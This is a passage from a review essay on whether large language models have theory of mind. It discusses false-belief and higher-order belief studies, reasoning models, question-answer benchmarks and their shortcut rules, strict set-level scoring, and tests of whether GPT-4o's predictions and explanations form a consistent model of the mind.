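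|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 4 | 82.1 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| 5 | 98.2 | 82.1 | 76.8 |
| 6 | 82.1 | 92.9 | 71.4 |

The paper became known for the last row, where GPT-4 scores above adults. That lead is weak evidence, because it amounts to 52 correct answers out of 56 against 46, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. The 56 answers also come from only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better.

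Street and colleagues took the majority's answer to each statement, so the 82.1% in the human column is how often a crowd was right, not how often a typical adult was. The crowd did better at fifth order than at fourth, which is odd if deeper nesting makes the statements harder. The researchers suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at fifth order. With 14 statements per order, a few unusually hard fourth-order statements could also explain the result, though the researchers looked for a flaw in those statements and found none.

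Across all orders, GPT-4 scored 88.6% and people 90.4%, which is not a significant difference. The smaller models did much worse. GPT-3.5 scored at chance, and Google's LaMDA answered "true" to everything.

### What reasoning models changed

All of these models answered without a reasoning trace. De Haan and colleagues tested reasoning models available in 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 Mini and Anthropic's Claude, which they ran with reasoning on and off. They first used a set of tests on which most 2023 models had scored below children aged seven to ten. GPT-5 made one partial mistake in the set.

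They then wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, replacing the popcorn with a see-through shoebox that has toys inside and is labelled "nike shoes". A model could earn full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, or half marks for correcting itself. On five of the seven kinds of alteration with published scores, Claude got full marks with reasoning switched on and 70% with it off. The other reasoning models also did well on these five.

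In another story, Jake puts toys in the shoebox, writes the misleading label himself and then reads it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, saying that Jake had put the toys in and knew the label was wrong. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could already solve the problem, but not reliably. They attribute the gains to models finding the right solution more consistently, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. They also cite research in which reinforcement learning mostly made models better at finding answers that the original model could already reach in some attempts.

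The improvement is clear, although the set of stories is small. The explanation for it is less certain. Claude with reasoning switched off is not the same as the model before reinforcement learning, and de Haan and colleagues did not measure how often such a model would find the right answer given many attempts. They propose that as the next experiment.

Every model did badly on the two remaining alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower *on* a chest, and Lin moves it *onto* a suitcase while Adu is out. In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium. The models answered that Adu would look in the old place, although the flower would be in plain view in the new one. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the first story a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the room to realise that Adu would see the flower.

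A simpler explanation is that it is reasonable to answer that Adu will look first where he left the flower. Both stories end with him entering the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. Neither mentions that he looks around, unlike Ullman's version with the cat on the box. De Haan and colleagues did not give these stories to people, so we can't tell how many adults would also have given the "wrong" answer.

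### Comparisons with people in 2026

In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026) gave five models and a group of people an adapted version of the Strange Stories. They varied how many useful clues each story contained and whether it included irrelevant details. The scores of older and smaller models depended heavily on the number of clues, and irrelevant details sometimes misled these models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did about as well as people even in the hardest condition. This is some evidence that good scores don't come only from obvious cues in the text.

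In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, to study how much of this ability could come from the statistics of language alone. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios. A character is present when somebody moves an object in half of the versions and away in the other half. The last sentence stops just before the location, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations.

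Only 14 of the 41 models reliably gave different probabilities depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who each read one passage in an earlier study. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

The researchers also found that no model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers. Knowing whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict what people said after the probabilities were taken into account. The models did match people in one smaller respect, as both were more inclined to name the old place when the sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". This makes sense, since we often say that somebody "thinks" something when we suspect it is false. The size of this effect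 in people was near the middle of the models' range.

Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to text can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, but that human sensitivity may need something more. Their evidence for the second claim is limited to the models they tested. Most had no more than 32 billion parameters, though a few with around 70 billion gave similar results. They left out the leading commercial models, partly because companies do not disclose how they train them. The models also had to complete the sentence without writing out any reasoning first.

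In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replaced stories with games in which a player has to guess what somebody else is thinking to choose a move. In the first game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the player would react to its choices. The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication, with 40 rounds against each. The researchers tested 2,099 model players and 251 people.

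GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the first game, and in the second it was better than people at adjusting how deeply it reasoned to suit the opponent. Without special prompting, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less than people in the first game. All three improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 matched people.

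The prompt may have made GPT-4.1 better at reading its opponent, since its predictions were better than chance. But DeepSeek and Gemini earned more with the prompt even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive, which is a simpler cause than theory of mind.

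### What a human score can tell us about a model

Testing people on an item is the best way to find out whether it is fair. The adults in the study by Trott and colleagues were wrong about one time in six on simple stories about a moved object, although researchers often assume that a competent adult would get everything right. The adults who read the altered stories failed half of them. When a model makes the same mistakes as people, those mistakes are not good evidence that it lacks theory of mind, though it may still lack it.

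Comparisons with children of a certain age are much less informative. Children's scores on different false-belief tasks are correlated, but a model's score on one task may not predict its score on another. GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on Kosinski's tasks but got about 80% of the tasks with transparent containers wrong.

The tests may also be hard for people and models for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues point out that people have to set aside what they know to say where Sally will look. A model may have no point of view of its own, in which case it skips the step that three-year-olds find hard. People may also lose track of a sentence with five nested thoughts, while a model can process the whole text again for every token it writes. But tests that involve seeing through a transparent container may be easier for people, who have looked through glass all their lives.

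Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, note that people with theory of mind wrote the training text and also rated the answers that developers used to improve the models. The patterns of human reasoning about minds are therefore already in the data, and a model might pass the tests by reproducing them. Children also learn from people who have theory of mind, but from far less language, and Ullman thinks there is reason to believe their minds are structured differently. He therefore answers Kosinski's dilemma by arguing that a test can be a good measure for children and a poor one for a machine, because what we conclude from an answer depends on what we know about how it was produced.

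Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute part of the disagreement to researchers asking different questions. Some ask whether models behave as people do, and others whether they compute the answer in the same way. Test scores can settle only the first question, because the second requires looking inside the model. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, and found that some of the mechanisms involved in false beliefs also respond to out-of-date photographs. Street and colleagues, however, argue that a process should count as a real ability if it is general and robust enough, even if it differs from the process people use.

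Pang and colleagues would accept a case built on several kinds of evidence, including tasks with an unfamiliar overall pattern, not just new names and objects. Such tasks soon become familiar. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories because developers could train on it, and he apologised in a footnote for the eight he had already published.

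## Large question-and-answer benchmarks and their shortcuts

Most of the tests described so far used between a handful and a few hundred stories. Computer scientists have also built much larger sets, called benchmarks, with fixed questions and answers that anyone can use to test a model. With thousands of questions, a gap of a few points between two models is less likely to be luck. But stories produced in bulk tend to resemble each other, so a model may be able to answer many of the questions correctly with a shortcut, a simple rule that involves no reasoning about mental states.

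### How researchers make the stories

The easiest way to build a large benchmark is to write a program that fills in templates. ToMi (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) consists of Sally-Anne stories with varying names, rooms and objects. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey of these benchmarks by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), lists ToMi's four kinds of question: where the object really is, where it was at the beginning, where a character thinks it is, and where one character thinks another will look. The program records every event, so it can also work out the answers.

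He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, extended the method to fourth-order questions. Here is one of their stories, slightly shortened:

1. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter the workshop, where a pear is in the red treasure chest.
2. Emma moves the pear to the blue suitcase and leaves.
3. Charlotte leaves, and then Benjamin.
4. Aiden moves the pear to the blue crate and leaves.
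5. Isabella moves the pear back to the red treasure chest and leaves.

A third-order question would be "Where does Charlotte think Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is?" The answer is the blue suitcase, because Charlotte saw none of the later moves. In half the stories, characters also make misleading claims about where things are, and the prompt explains who will believe whom.

Template stories are stilted, so other researchers have had language models write stories instead. The stories in BigToM follow an outline that the researchers designed and a model filled in. A character wants something and forms a belief, and then something changes that the character may or may not notice. In one story, a nurse who wants tea fills a flask with it, and a colleague swaps the tea for coffee while the nurse is out of the room. The questions are about what the nurse believes or will do. The characters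 in OpenToM, whose stories are also model-written, have personalities and preferences. For example, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, but Grant moves them away. The model being tested has to say whether Matthew's attitude to this is positive, neutral or negative.

The stories read better, but a program no longer keeps track of events, so mistakes get in. De Haan and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had to correct errors in BigToM. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) left out 50 BigToM questions because the stories never mentioned the event the answer depended on.

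Conversations are closer to everyday life, and they rarely state who knows what. In FANToM, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), people join and leave small talk that a language model wrote. In one conversation, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever while Kailey is away getting a coffee. The test question is what breed Kailey would think the dog is when she comes back, and the right answer is that she doesn't know. A model that answers "a golden retriever" has used the whole conversation instead of only the part Kailey heard.

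Two benchmarks combine text with videos of simulated people in a household. MMToM-QA shows one person looking for something. Suppose the text mentions that there is milk in the fridge, and the video shows a woman opening the fridge, closing it and walking to a cupboard. She is more likely to be looking for a wine glass than for the milk. Cognitive scientists developed inverse planning for this kind of inference. MuMA-ToM shows two people, and some of its questions are about whether one is trying to help or hinder the other. If Mary sends Tom to an empty drawer to find a book, the answer depends on whether she had seen the book somewhere else. Video is still hard for small models. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got 45% on MMToM-QA, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, and 43%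 on MuMA-ToM, which has three options.

The remaining benchmarks cover a wider range of abilities. *ToMBench* (2024) has 8 tasks covering 31 abilities, including understanding faux pas, hints and persuasion. In an item on what speakers imply, for example, Laura might say "some of them are broken" after opening some of her twenty parcels, and the model would have to judge how many she probably thinks are broken. *ToMBench* uses only newly written items, in case models had already seen the published psychological tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is broader still, with 46 types of task in two languages. The performance of the 22 models tested, including GPT-5.1, varied a great deal between types of task.

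*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) uses 895 stories from ToMBench but requires the model to list what every character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and then label each belief, for instance as true or false. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but wrongly list that Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, even though Bob did not see the move. A question about where Bob will look would not reveal this error.

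### Sizes and recent scores

The table covers the text benchmarks. The GPT-5.4 scores come from *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model on samples from three benchmarks and told it to reason step by step. The scores for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, come from Chung and colleagues (October 2026), who also used samples. The human score on ToMBench comes from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the size of ToMi comes from *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025).

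| Benchmark | Size, with human score where available | Questions | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 5,994 questions | Real and original location; first- and second-order beliefs | Luna 71% |
| Hi-ToM | About 600 questions | Real location; first- to fourth-order beliefs | GPT-5.4 78%, Luna 65% |
| BigToM | 1,200 questions in Chung and colleagues' sample | First-order beliefs and actions | GPT-5.4 99%, Luna 85% |
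| OpenToM | Over 20,000 questions | Locations, consequences of moves, attitudes | Luna 58% |
| FANToM | 256 conversations, about 10,000 questions; people got 87.5% of question sets entirely right | What someone who was away believes; who knows what | GPT-5.4 88%, Luna 72% |
| ToMBench | 2,860 questions; people 85.4% | 31 abilities | Luna 74% |
| CogToM | Over 8,000 questions | 46 types of task | Luna 82% |
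| OmniToM | 22,343 beliefs in 895 stories | List and label every relevant belief | Best model: 62 out of 100 for listing, 86% for labelling |

The two models' scores are not directly comparable. Lei and colleagues used only BigToM's questions about what a character believes after seeing or missing an event, while Chung and colleagues included other kinds. Across Chung and colleagues' nine benchmarks, GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, averaged 71.6% and Luna only 70.9%. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to understand people better, and the result may be partly because the models had to answer with only an option's label.

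Averages also depend on which questions they include. Jev, a model that can only choose among given options, had the highest overall score, 73.2%. Without the control questions, its score fell to 69.1%, and GPT-3.5 scored highest with 70.9%.

OmniToM scores a model's list of beliefs by combining how many of the reference beliefs it includes with how many of its beliefs are in the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference beliefs after doing best on 21 stories that people had annotated. A model may therefore lose points for listing sensible beliefs that Claude left out.

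### Searching for hard stories

Developers can train on any benchmark once it is public. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ExploreToM, a generator that produces new stories on demand and searches for ones that the model being tested gets wrong.

A language model first generates a setting with suitable characters, rooms and objects. The plot then comes from a small formal language of actions, such as entering or leaving a room, moving an object and telling someone something. Each action has conditions (Charles can enter the kitchen only if he is not already in it) and rules for how it changes the world and the characters' beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the room, the program records that the apple is salted, that Beth and Anne know this, and that each knows the other knows.

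Two further options leave characters unaware of what another character knows or has missed. Diane may be watching in secret, so that she knows about the salt but Beth does not know that Diane knows. Or Anne may be distracted by her phone and miss an event that everyone else thinks she saw. The program computes all the answers from its own records, without a language model.

The number of possible plots is enormous, so ExploreToM uses A* search, a standard method for exploring the most promising options first. It builds a story three actions at a time and gives each unfinished story a score:

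score = accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − share of continuations that fit)

Accuracy is the fraction of questions about the story so far that the tested model answers correctly. The second term comes from 50 random continuations, and is smaller if more of them meet the user's requirements, such as having three characters. Its weight is only 0.1, so difficulty affects the score much more than the requirements do. The search extends stories with low scores first. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly and half of the continuations meet the requirements, the score is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. A story on which the model answers 70% correctly scores at least 0.70, so the search would extend the first story before this one.

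Sclar and colleagues tried this on 18 kinds of story, with 90 stories of each kind for each model. GPT-4o answered 9% of first-order questions correctly on its worst kind and 77% on its best. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 0% and 75%. Both models date from 2024, and the search had selected the stories because these models failed on them. Even a model that made mistakes at random would do badly on stories chosen this way. In a mixed sample that also included second-order questions, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories selected against it and 68% on stories selected against Llama. Those scores better indicate how it handles such plots in general, though they still come from a search for failures.

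The answers seem sound, since a human reader agreed with 99% of them in a check of 100 questions. Agreement fell to 89% after a language model rewrote the plots as natural prose, so Sclar and colleagues test models on the plain versions.

ExploreToM also separates questions whose answer depends on which character is asked about from questions on which all the characters agree. Only the first kind requires the model to distinguish one character's beliefs from another's. GPT-4o answered 58% of the first kind correctly but only 37% of the second, and Llama and a third model showed the same pattern. Many of the failures were therefore in state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of where things are and who witnessed what. A low score on ExploreToM does not by itself show that a model confuses different characters' beliefs.

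Sclar and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 plots from ToMi's three actions, and at least 78% of them contained no question on which the characters would disagree. A very large template benchmark can therefore include few real tests of theory of mind, unless its makers select for them.

### An audit for shortcuts

When Zhong and colleagues trained a model on Hi-ToM, it oddly did better on third- and fourth-order questions (over 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%), and the reasoning it wrote out made little sense. They suspected that it had found a shortcut, so they devised an audit to look for shortcuts in eight datasets.

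In the audit, a language model reads a small, varied sample of questions with their correct answers and proposes surface rules that might produce those answers, such as "choose the last container mentioned". The researchers turn each rule into a short program that involves no training and run it on other questions from the same dataset. The baseline is either random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever does better. A rule counts as a shortcut if it beats this baseline by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant.

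The second part tests for clues in the wording, such as correct options that tend to be longer or to share more words with the story. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and divides it by the total uncertainty about which option is correct. The result ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose every question has a longer and a shorter option. If the longer one is correct half the time, length doesn't help identify the correct option and the result is 0. If it is correct 90% of the time, the result is 0.53.

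Zhong and colleagues average this number over all the features and flag a dataset at 0.15 or more. If length were the only feature, a score of 0.15 would mean the longer option was correct about 72% of the time. The averaging is a weakness because it could hide a strong clue among useless ones. For example, one feature at 0.53 and three at zero average only 0.13, so the dataset would not be flagged.

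Four of the eight datasets failed. The table gives the main rules for each.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost character in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For rooms, name the only or most prominent room; for containers, name the last one mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | If asked whether someone knows, answer "yes" if the name appears in the conversation; reject any option that the text "does not provide" the information | 86% of the questions they cover |
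| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container; for "at the beginning", name the first | 75% |

OpenToM, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM passed, as did ToMATO, a set of conversations with questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge. Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions about intentions are harder to answer by rule than questions that only require tracking events.

Some of these rules are less damaging than they look. Naming the last container is the correct way to say where the object really is in a ToMi story, and that question is only a control. One of the FANToM rules also applies to questions about facts. An audit limited to questions on which the characters' beliefs differ would be more informative.

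The Hi-ToM rule is more serious because it applies to belief questions. One question about the pear story is where Charlotte thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. Charlotte is the outermost character, and the pear was in the blue suitcase when she left, so the rule gives the blue suitcase, which is correct. This third-order question can therefore be answered by knowing where the pear was when Charlotte left, without considering Aiden or Isabella.

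The rule fails if the names are reversed and the question is where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is. The correct answer is still the blue suitcase, because Aiden and Isabella both watched Charlotte leave while the pear was there. But Isabella left last, after putting the pear back in the red treasure chest, so the rule gives the red treasure chest. Zhong and colleagues report that the rule is right 95% of the time, and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions, which would require questions like the reversed one to be rare. Yet He and colleagues say that they chose the characters in each question at random, which should make such questions common. Either the sample was unusual or the program that Zhong and colleagues ran differed slightly from the rule they describe.

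A small correction makes the rule work in both cases. It should find which of the named characters left first and give the object's location at that moment. The corrected rule is always right for single-room stories without misleading claims, however many nested thoughts the question contains. So the concern about Hi-ToM remains even if the published rule needs correcting.

A shortcut in a dataset does not mean that models use it. On all four datasets that failed, the rules scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o, a gap that would be unlikely if GPT-4o were following them. GPT-5.4's 78% on Hi-ToM is also well below the rules' 95%. Zhong and colleagues consider these benchmarks acceptable for evaluation and object mainly to using them for training, where a model has every opportunity to learn the rule.

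### Scoring whole sets of questions

Most benchmarks score each question separately, which inflates the scores of models that guess or reason inconsistently. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. A model that knows what Kailey missed should be able to answer any question about it, however it is worded.

FANToM therefore has six types of question about each piece of information:

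- what Kailey believes about the dog's breed, in the model's own words;
- the same question with two options;
- a request to list everyone who could correctly say what breed the dog is;
- a request to list everyone who knows that it is a golden retriever;
- a yes-or-no version of each of the two list questions, for every person in the conversation.

The strictest measure gives credit only if the model answers every question in a set correctly. Kim and colleagues left out the first type of question when comparing models with people. Graduate students got 28 of 32 sets (87.5%) entirely right. GPT-4, told to reason step by step, got 26.6% of sets entirely right in June 2023 and 14.8% in October with the same version of the model. It scored much higher on single types of question. For example, without step-by-step reasoning, it scored about 90 out of 100 in June on the yes-or-no questions about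 who knew a fact.

The list questions also prevent a model from doing well by always assuming ignorance, because it has to name the people who do know. That strategy would work on the two-option questions, where the right answer is always the one based on what the absent person heard, as it could on the original faux pas test.

A model's ordinary score doesn't determine its score on the strict measure, which counts a set only if every answer in it is right. Suppose a model gets 88% on each of six question types, about what GPT-5.4 gets on FANToM's belief questions. It will get 88% of the sets entirely right if its mistakes all fall on the same sets, 46% (0.88⁶) if they are independent of each other, and only 28% if no two fall on the same set. Lei and colleagues scored questions one at a time, so we don't know how close GPT-5.4 comes to the students' 87.5% on the strict measure.

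A single mistake anywhere in a set fails the strict measure, so a low score can have several causes, and the pattern of mistakes is more informative. In FANToM, the students correctly answered every question about who could name the breed in 29 sets, and in 28 of those they got everything else right too. GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly in 40.2% of sets, but made a mistake elsewhere in about a third of those sets. This suggests that it was not answering from a single consistent record of who knew what.

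Other benchmarks have similar measures. ToMi's creators proposed counting a story as correct only if every answer about it was right. He et al. count a higher-order answer as correct only if the model also got the lower-order questions on that story right. By this standard, GPT-4 in 2023 was nearly perfect on the pear's real location but scored nearly zero on fourth-order questions. It seems to have often answered an easier question than the one asked, since 72% of its second-order answers matched its first-order answers, when only 31% should have.

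### Breadth, new stories or audits

A broad benchmark protects against judging a model by one kind of task. ToMBench, unlike Hi-ToM, would show that a model follows moved objects perfectly but misses every hint. But breadth doesn't prevent shortcuts, because 46 types of task can each have their own. Breadth also makes a single average score harder to interpret. ToMBench's stories were new in 2024 but have been public since then, so later models may have been trained on them.

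Generating new stories is the best protection against memorised answers, but it doesn't stop models from using learned patterns, which is why ExploreToM failed the audit. It searches for plots that a particular language model gets wrong, but those plots may still be easy for a two-line program. GPT-4o scored 61% on a sample selected to be hard for it, while simple rules scored 87% on the dataset that Zhong and colleagues audited.

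Auditing is the only one of the three that directly checks Quesque and Rossetti's mentalizing condition, that no simpler process should be enough for success. It is also the most valuable, because it can reveal problems in the other two kinds of benchmark. But it only finds rules that a person thinks of or a language model generates. Zhong and colleagues accept that they may have missed shortcuts, including in the four datasets that passed, and a dataset would still have passed if a rule beat guessing by 19 points.

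Audits would be more useful if researchers also used them to choose questions. Once they know a rule, they can select the questions it gets wrong, such as the one that begins with Isabella, and report models' scores on those separately. A model that scores as well on these questions as on the rest is not relying on that rule. Psychologists moved from testing true beliefs to testing false ones for the same reason.

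## Do the answers come from one model of the mind?

Even a model that uses none of the known shortcuts may answer each kind of question by a different method. People, by contrast, seem to use a single understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, both to predict that Sally will go to the basket and to explain afterwards why she went there. Researchers disagree about whether a language model needs such a single understanding to count as having theory of mind, and few have tested for it.

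### Same answers or same method

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman treat the attribution of mental states as a function from an observed action to the belief or desire behind it. Saying that a model has theory of mind can then mean that it gives the same outputs as people, or that it also computes them in the same way. Some researchers mean, more strongly, that both people and the model run a causal model of the mind backwards, as in inverse planning. This is a stronger claim than saying they use the same method, because psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states. People may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from a visible feature, such as a frown, to a mental state.

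According to Hu and colleagues, most favourable studies of language models compare the models' answers with people's, while most sceptical ones use altered stories to show that the models' method differs from ours. Both kinds of study can be right about the same model, since it could give the same answers as people by a different method.

Hu and colleagues prefer to ask how a system produces its answers. They give the example of the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches its own forehead and not the mirror. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would pass without recognising itself.

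They also argue, on practical grounds, that there are too many social situations to test them all, and that a developer can fix failures one at a time without improving the method. In Ullman's example of the memorised multiplication table, the developer could keep adding problems that the machine got wrong, and its score would rise without it learning to multiply. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models that nobody updates. They also favour tests that keep the principle but change the situation. In one, a model learns from figures that save effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then has to predict what a figure will do when a barrier has a hole in it.

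The formal definition that Cuzzolin proposed in June 2026 has two parts:

f: agents → models
m: environments → insights

The function f turns what an observer has learned about an agent, or a type of agent, into a model m of that agent. The model turns a situation into "insights", such as what the agent feels, intends or will do next. For example, someone who has worked with a colleague for years might use their model of her to infer that, when the coffee machine is broken, she is annoyed and will go to the café. The observer keeps revising f with experience.

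This definition fits either side of the dispute, because m could be a long enough table of ready-made answers. Cuzzolin adds eight stricter principles. For example, the observer should start by assuming that others think as it does, form hypotheses about them, and look for more evidence when unsure. But none of them requires the insights to agree with each other, so a system could predict that the colleague will go to the café and explain her trip by something that would have kept her at her desk.

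### Whether the method matters

The best philosophical case for looking only at behaviour comes from interpretationism. As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) summarises it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. By the same reasoning, a model would have theory of mind if it consistently treated people as having beliefs and desires, whatever happened inside it. The paper tested whether models' own behaviour is coherent in this way. For the most capable models, a single hidden value per case was enough to reconstruct their responses to 16 different prompts with high accuracy. This result doesn't show whether the beliefs that models attribute to other people are equally coherent.

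Someone who asks a chatbot how a friend will take bad news needs a correct prediction, and it makes no difference to them how the chatbot arrived at it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that models match people on static tests, but finds limited evidence that the match extends to internal mechanisms. It also describes the debate over how people reason about other minds as unresolved, which makes it hard to demand that models copy the human method.

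The best argument for a causal model of the mind is that someone who understands why people act can work out what they will do in a situation that has never come up before. A causal model also lets us plan how to change what somebody thinks, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out. To persuade the friend to see a doctor, you need to know which belief is keeping them at home. Doering and colleagues object that a language model can predict where a person will probably go but has no separate setting for that person's beliefs that a researcher could change before running the prediction again. A researcher can describe a different belief in the prompt, but the prediction may not change as it should.

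I would expect even someone who cares only about behaviour to want a model that behaves well in situations nobody has tested.

Researchers can check whether a model's answers agree across situations without knowing how people reason or what happens inside the model.

### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) carried out such a check in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a theory of mind, like any theory, has to be a single set of principles that both predicts and explains. It should be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it works the same way in different settings) and consistent (its explanations fit its predictions). It need not resemble the human theory, so a model with a strange theory of people would still count as abstract and consistent if it applied that theory everywhere.

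In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a character called Jason is in a room with a closed box next to him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. Nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents make 243 cases. The researchers described each case to GPT-4o, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

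MovieWorld has the same structure. The character is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance, and the character has beliefs about which kind each one is. The earlier film corresponds to the box, and waiting replaces walking.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of simple rule-based models. The human-like one takes account of beliefs, desires and costs, and others leave something out. An earlier draft by Muchovej and colleagues gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o agreed with each:

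| Rule-based model | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 87% | 60% |
| Desires and costs only | 66% | 49% |
| Costs only (always the box or the earlier film) | 74% | 45% |

GPT-4o's answers fitted the human-like model best in both worlds, which the researchers take as a sign that its predictions may be coherent. But the human-like model's answer is "box" in 85% of cases, because the walk is worthwhile only if Jason thinks the basket has something he likes and the box doesn't. Always answering "box" would have matched that model almost as well as GPT-4o did.

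GPT-4o's choices followed a more sophisticated pattern than that. It almost always chose to wait when there was a good reason to, but it often did so without one too. The percentages imply that it chose the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where the human-like model did, and in 29 others. In MovieWorld it chose the later film in all 36 of the corresponding cases, and in 97 others.

To test abstractness, the researchers checked how well GPT-4o's probabilities in one world predicted those in the other. They also reversed the task, telling the model what the character did and asking what he believed, what he liked, or both. A single theory applied in the same way to both worlds should give correlations close to 1.

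| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that only the belief inferences carry over reliably. The low correlations are weaker evidence against a single model of the mind if the two worlds are not quite equivalent, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but nobody can watch only the romance in an action-romance, so somebody who hates action films might sensibly wait for a pure romance. Waiting 90 minutes may also seem less of a burden than the researchers assumed, and in many of the cases the wait is the only reason to prefer one option. The same theory could then give different predictions in the two worlds because the burdens differ.

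### Do its explanations fit its predictions?

The third study avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within each world. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples and thinks the box contains only apples. If the researchers then describe a character with that belief and dislike, GPT-4o should predict that he will go to the basket, even if its inference about Jason was wrong.

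In the stricter version of the test, the researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions to calculate what it should infer from each action, then compared this with what it did infer. The correlations fell well short of the near-perfect agreement that they expected of a consistent theory. The more lenient version asked only whether the inferred mental state, given back to GPT-4o, led it to predict the action it was meant to explain. The draft has these figures:

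| Inferred mental state | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 58% | 83% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 56% | 89% |

Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences is too strong for MovieWorld. The last row comes from 18 questions per world, half about each action, so choosing mental states without regard to the action would succeed about half the time. GPT-4o's 10 out of 18 in ContainerWorld is close to that, but its 16 out of 18 in MovieWorld is far above it. It was more consistent in MovieWorld even though its predictions there were less like a person's than in ContainerWorld.

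The study also lacks a human comparison. People might also give different answers about fruit and films, and without knowing how different, we can't say how far below them GPT-4o falls. The researchers read the model's probabilities from single answer words, so it couldn't reason in writing first. They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other models to do similarly, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on a newer one, so the result is not evidence about the models of late 2026.

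The games in the study by Sohail and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about a later model, GPT-5. The researchers fitted several mathematical models to each group's choices in the game between employee and employer. In one, the player learns only which moves have worked. In another, the player predicts the employer's behaviour from its past moves, and in a third, the player also considers how the employer will react to the player's own moves. The third fitted people best, and the study reports signs of such reasoning in language models too, to a degree that varied with the developer and the model's size. A good fit in one game doesn't show that the same reasoning would carry over to another, which the fruit and films were designed to test.

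### Knowing what Mary knows

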